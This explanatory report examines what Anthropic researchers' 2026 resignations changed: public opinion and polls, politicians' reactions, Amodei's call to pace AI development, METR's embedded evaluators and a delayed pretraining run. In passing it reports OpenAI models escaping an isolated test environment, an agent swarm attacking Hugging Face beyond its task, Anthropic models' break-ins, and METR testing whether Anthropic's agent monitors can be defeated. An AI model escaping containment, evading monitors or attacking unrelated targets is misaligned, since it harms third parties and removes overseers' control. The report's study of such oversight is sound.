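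Coxon's message was also much simpler than Sharma's. It is hard to find anything in Sharma's two pages as direct as Coxon's warning of extinction.

Lichtenberg emphasises anger about AI data centres. He cites surveys showing that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71 per cent of respondents in two polls opposed having one built locally. He argues that people who already resented the industry were more ready to believe a warning about it.

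This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels" of hostility. Sharma's letter also fits Lichtenberg's argument poorly. If the argument were right, the letter should have been better received than Leike was in 2024, because it appeared just as opinion was turning.

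Another difference between Coxon and Sharma is that current employees supported Coxon, while nobody at Anthropic is known to have publicly confirmed what Sharma said about pressure. Lichtenberg lists Joe Benton alongside Hubinger and Marks. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", but he had already left the company.

Well-known people then discussed the thread. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) names the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the commentators Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball. Lichtenberg mentions senators from both sides of American politics. Their attention gave news outlets more reason to cover the story, and the coverage drew more people in.

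Social scientists have studied this kind of self-reinforcing attention. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call one form of it an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. In a related process, the information cascade, people sensibly copy others. Suppose each person's private hunch about a warning is right two times in three. If the first two people publicly say they believe the warning, a third whose own hunch is against it has reason to go along with them. The fourth then learns nothing from the third person's agreement, and the same is true for everyone who follows, so a million people may seem to agree when only two have contributed their own judgment.

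A cascade can start from a true claim or a false one, so Lichtenberg warns that the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton. The Journal's report contains signs of a cascade. Page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, and a book on the same danger co-written by Nate Soares sold more copies in a day than it usually did in a week.

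Deliberate publicity had not been enough before. The film director Daniel Roher released a documentary about AI risk in March and told the Journal he had expected it to have a bigger impact. Several helpful conditions coincided in September, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Anthropic's name may well have added to the effect of the other conditions, but Sharma's letter suggests that the name alone would have had little effect.

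### What the polls measured

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 69 per cent said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. The reported results do not separate Anthropic from its competitors. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the headline figures in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also cover attitudes to AI as a whole.

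These polls also make it hard to tell how much Coxon changed public opinion. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, just after he resigned, in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo and YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 per cent already thought this outcome somewhat or very likely. The ten-point difference does not measure a rise in fear, because the surveys asked different questions and a person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely.

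The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Anthropic's own survey, also from late 2025, 27 per cent of respondents chose an AI that escapes control and destroys civilisation as one of their fears, which put it last on the list. Job losses came first, at 64 per cent.

Researchers could test the effect of the employer's name more directly by showing the same resignation letter to two randomly assigned groups, with Anthropic named as the employer for one group and OpenAI for the other. They could then ask both groups how much they believed the letter and what they now thought of the company. Without such evidence, the comparison rests on a handful of cases that differ in date and accusation as well as employer.

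## What did the resignations change?

Jacob Coxon's resignation changed how openly politicians talked about the danger of AI, but its effect on Anthropic's decisions is much harder to establish. Employees of several AI companies had called for help in slowing AI down six weeks before he posted his thread, and Anthropic had already paused some of its work eight days before the thread.

The table lists the main events of the second half of 2026, with a judgment on whether a resignation caused each one, hastened it or made no visible difference.

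| Date | Event | Probable effect of a resignation |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None, since it came before Coxon or Zarkesh left |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some training and evaluations | None from Coxon's thread, which came later |
| 8 to 10 September | American and British politicians react to Coxon | Caused the reactions, or at least their timing |
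| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace and promises embedded evaluators | May have hastened the essay |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that evaluators have started work | Indirect, through the September promise |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | Did not prevent it |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next pretraining run and moves staff to safety work | Indirect at most |

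### What was already under way

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July letter, according to Lichtenberg, and another count puts the number above 1,300. After reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment, the signatories asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, so the idea had senior supporters at both companies while Coxon was still working on pretraining.

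The letter did not commit any company to slow down. Anthropic went a little further on 31 August, when it announced that it had paused some training and evaluations. Coxon still worked there at the time and may have argued for such measures internally, but his public resignation cannot have prompted them.

Outside scrutiny of Anthropic began even earlier. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review of the company's pilot report on sabotage risk from October 2025, more than three months before Sharma resigned. METR published three more pieces of work on Anthropic between March and May 2026. In one, it tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Anthropic later gave METR much deeper access, extending a relationship that predated all three public resignations.

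### How politicians responded

The reaction to Coxon in the first 48 hours is the best evidence that a resignation changed anything. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and that Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg thought no earlier warning from AI researchers had produced such an immediate response from both sides of politics.

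Coxon probably prompted these politicians to speak when they did without being the source of everything they wanted. Lichtenberg's description suggests that Sanders had started work on his legislation before the thread appeared. Politicians also had other reasons to be wary of the industry. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

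A bill that cited Coxon, or a committee that relied on former employees' testimony to draft one, would also be firmer evidence of influence than a senator's remark. In late November, Coxon and Amodei were both still asking for political action. On the day of the stock market debut, Coxon told AFP that political action was "the only thing that will slow down the AI companies", according to The Standard. Eleven days later, Amodei offered what he called an early outline of possible legislation.

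In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprinted, Amodei recalled that his June proposal to let the government block model releases had been outside or on the edge of the "Overton window", the range of politically acceptable ideas. He understood that the window had since moved, but he did not say why. Coxon's resignation came in the months in between, but so did the Hugging Face attack and the July letter.

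### Amodei's September essay

Four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He said two developments over the previous few months had convinced him, neither of them a resignation. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

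He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought they had no good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone in a sophisticated way, and studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well.

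His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
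2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

The evaluators come first because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can verify it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as arguing that companies should start setting standards together without waiting for laws, and that this would work better with evaluators permanently in place.

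Coxon had also called for American labs to agree to slow down and had suggested a temporary ban on improving models. Amodei did not adopt the ban. Amodei's only immediate commitment was to embedded evaluators, which Coxon had not asked for in the thread.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a former employee had just accused it of gambling with people's lives, so its chief executive had an obvious incentive not to credit that employee. His stated reasons are therefore not conclusive, but independent evidence supports them. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up sharply, mostly because of AI. And when Sam Altman endorsed the essay, he said that pacing the frontier had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", which probably means the discussions began before Coxon's thread.

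Coxon's resignation may have influenced when Amodei published his essay, and it almost certainly helped the essay get attention. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the timing "impeccable", partly because the resignation had already brought safety concerns into the mainstream. Alberto also thought a slowdown was easier to propose because two American companies had a long lead.

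Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, saw that lead differently. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to go public, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. On this view, even if Coxon did hasten the essay's publication, he helped strengthen AI executives' claim to set the rules for their own industry.

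Other executives quickly supported the call to slow down, but to different degrees. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not stop a lab from using its strongest models to build the next ones.

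The second and third steps depended on governments that did not want a slowdown. Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

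Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish.

The terms seem to have been in dispute until shortly before the announcement. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Some experts also worried that the reviewers might not be independent, because the labs choose them.

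Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The rule on shares matters because people move between the two organisations, as Joe Benton did in August.

Two METR reports published on 5 November show both the value and the limits of inside access. They came from a separate project that Anthropic began with METR earlier in the year. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that METR interviewed staff and studied internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate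 as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

That account of the pace inside Anthropic is more precise than Coxon's or Zarkesh's, because confidentiality limited what those two could reveal. But readers cannot fully check it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, conceded that "we redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

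The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Evaluators can evidently disagree with Anthropic in public, though they still cannot make it stop.

### The delayed run and the reassigned researchers

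On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) quotes him as saying the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and "the quality of its alignment".

Anthropic also reassigned staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were following. A hundred people is about 2 per cent of the September headcount, but a larger share of the researchers who make models more capable.

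Amodei defended the six-week delay as substantial, since the leading American labs are often only a few months apart and the gap with China is generally 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind, and between about an eighth and a quarter of the gap with China. But outsiders know the original November date only from the company, so they cannot tell whether the run would otherwise have started on time, though the embedded evaluators may be able to.

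Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. He presented the delay and the other measures as showing that Anthropic believed in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. These included mandatory testing and a power for regulators to block a model's release, training or internal use. That power was much broader than the emergency power in Anthropic's leaked draft bill. According to thezvi, he also opposed any broad override of state laws, after the draft had been heavily criticized for overriding some of them. Calvin and the bill's other critics are therefore a more likely cause of this change than anyone who resigned.

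The delay also went further than Anthropic had indicated in its October prospectus, according to thezvi's reading of the document. Between the filing and the delay, METR reported the acceleration, and Anthropic completed its share sale, which gave it more money to cover the cost of a late model. Coxon kept campaigning during those weeks and may have added to the pressure, but his resignation was more than two months old.

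Zarkesh's letter cannot have prompted these measures, which he praised, because he publicised it on 1 December, the day after Amodei's announcement. Worries about losing more people like him might have prompted them. Coxon suggested this when he said labs talked about slowing down to keep their staff, but nobody has produced evidence of it from inside Anthropic.

### What continued, and the contrast with February

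The share sale broke records, and training continued. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed one run of an unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. METR's figures do not show whether Amodei's call slowed anything, because most of the year they cover came before it. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress and, in McCandlish's summary, thought development could by default get even faster.

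Sharma's resignation in February had no comparable political effect, judging by Lichtenberg's comparison. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment, a step away from what a worried safety researcher might have wanted. In March METR published its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The timing alone does not show that his resignation caused either event, and METR had begun such reviews the previous autumn.

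The same caution applies to crediting Coxon's resignation with changes at Anthropic. He resigned in the same few months that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, and AI began to speed up research inside the labs. Any of these could have led Anthropic to act, and they also help explain why Coxon left and why people listened to him. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators doesn't show whether the labs were responding to him or to these events, because he had accused both companies.

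Records from before 8 September would help most in judging whether Coxon's thread changed what Anthropic did. If the company was already negotiating employee-like access with METR, or had already drafted Amodei's essay, the thread at most hastened a decision Anthropic would have made anyway.
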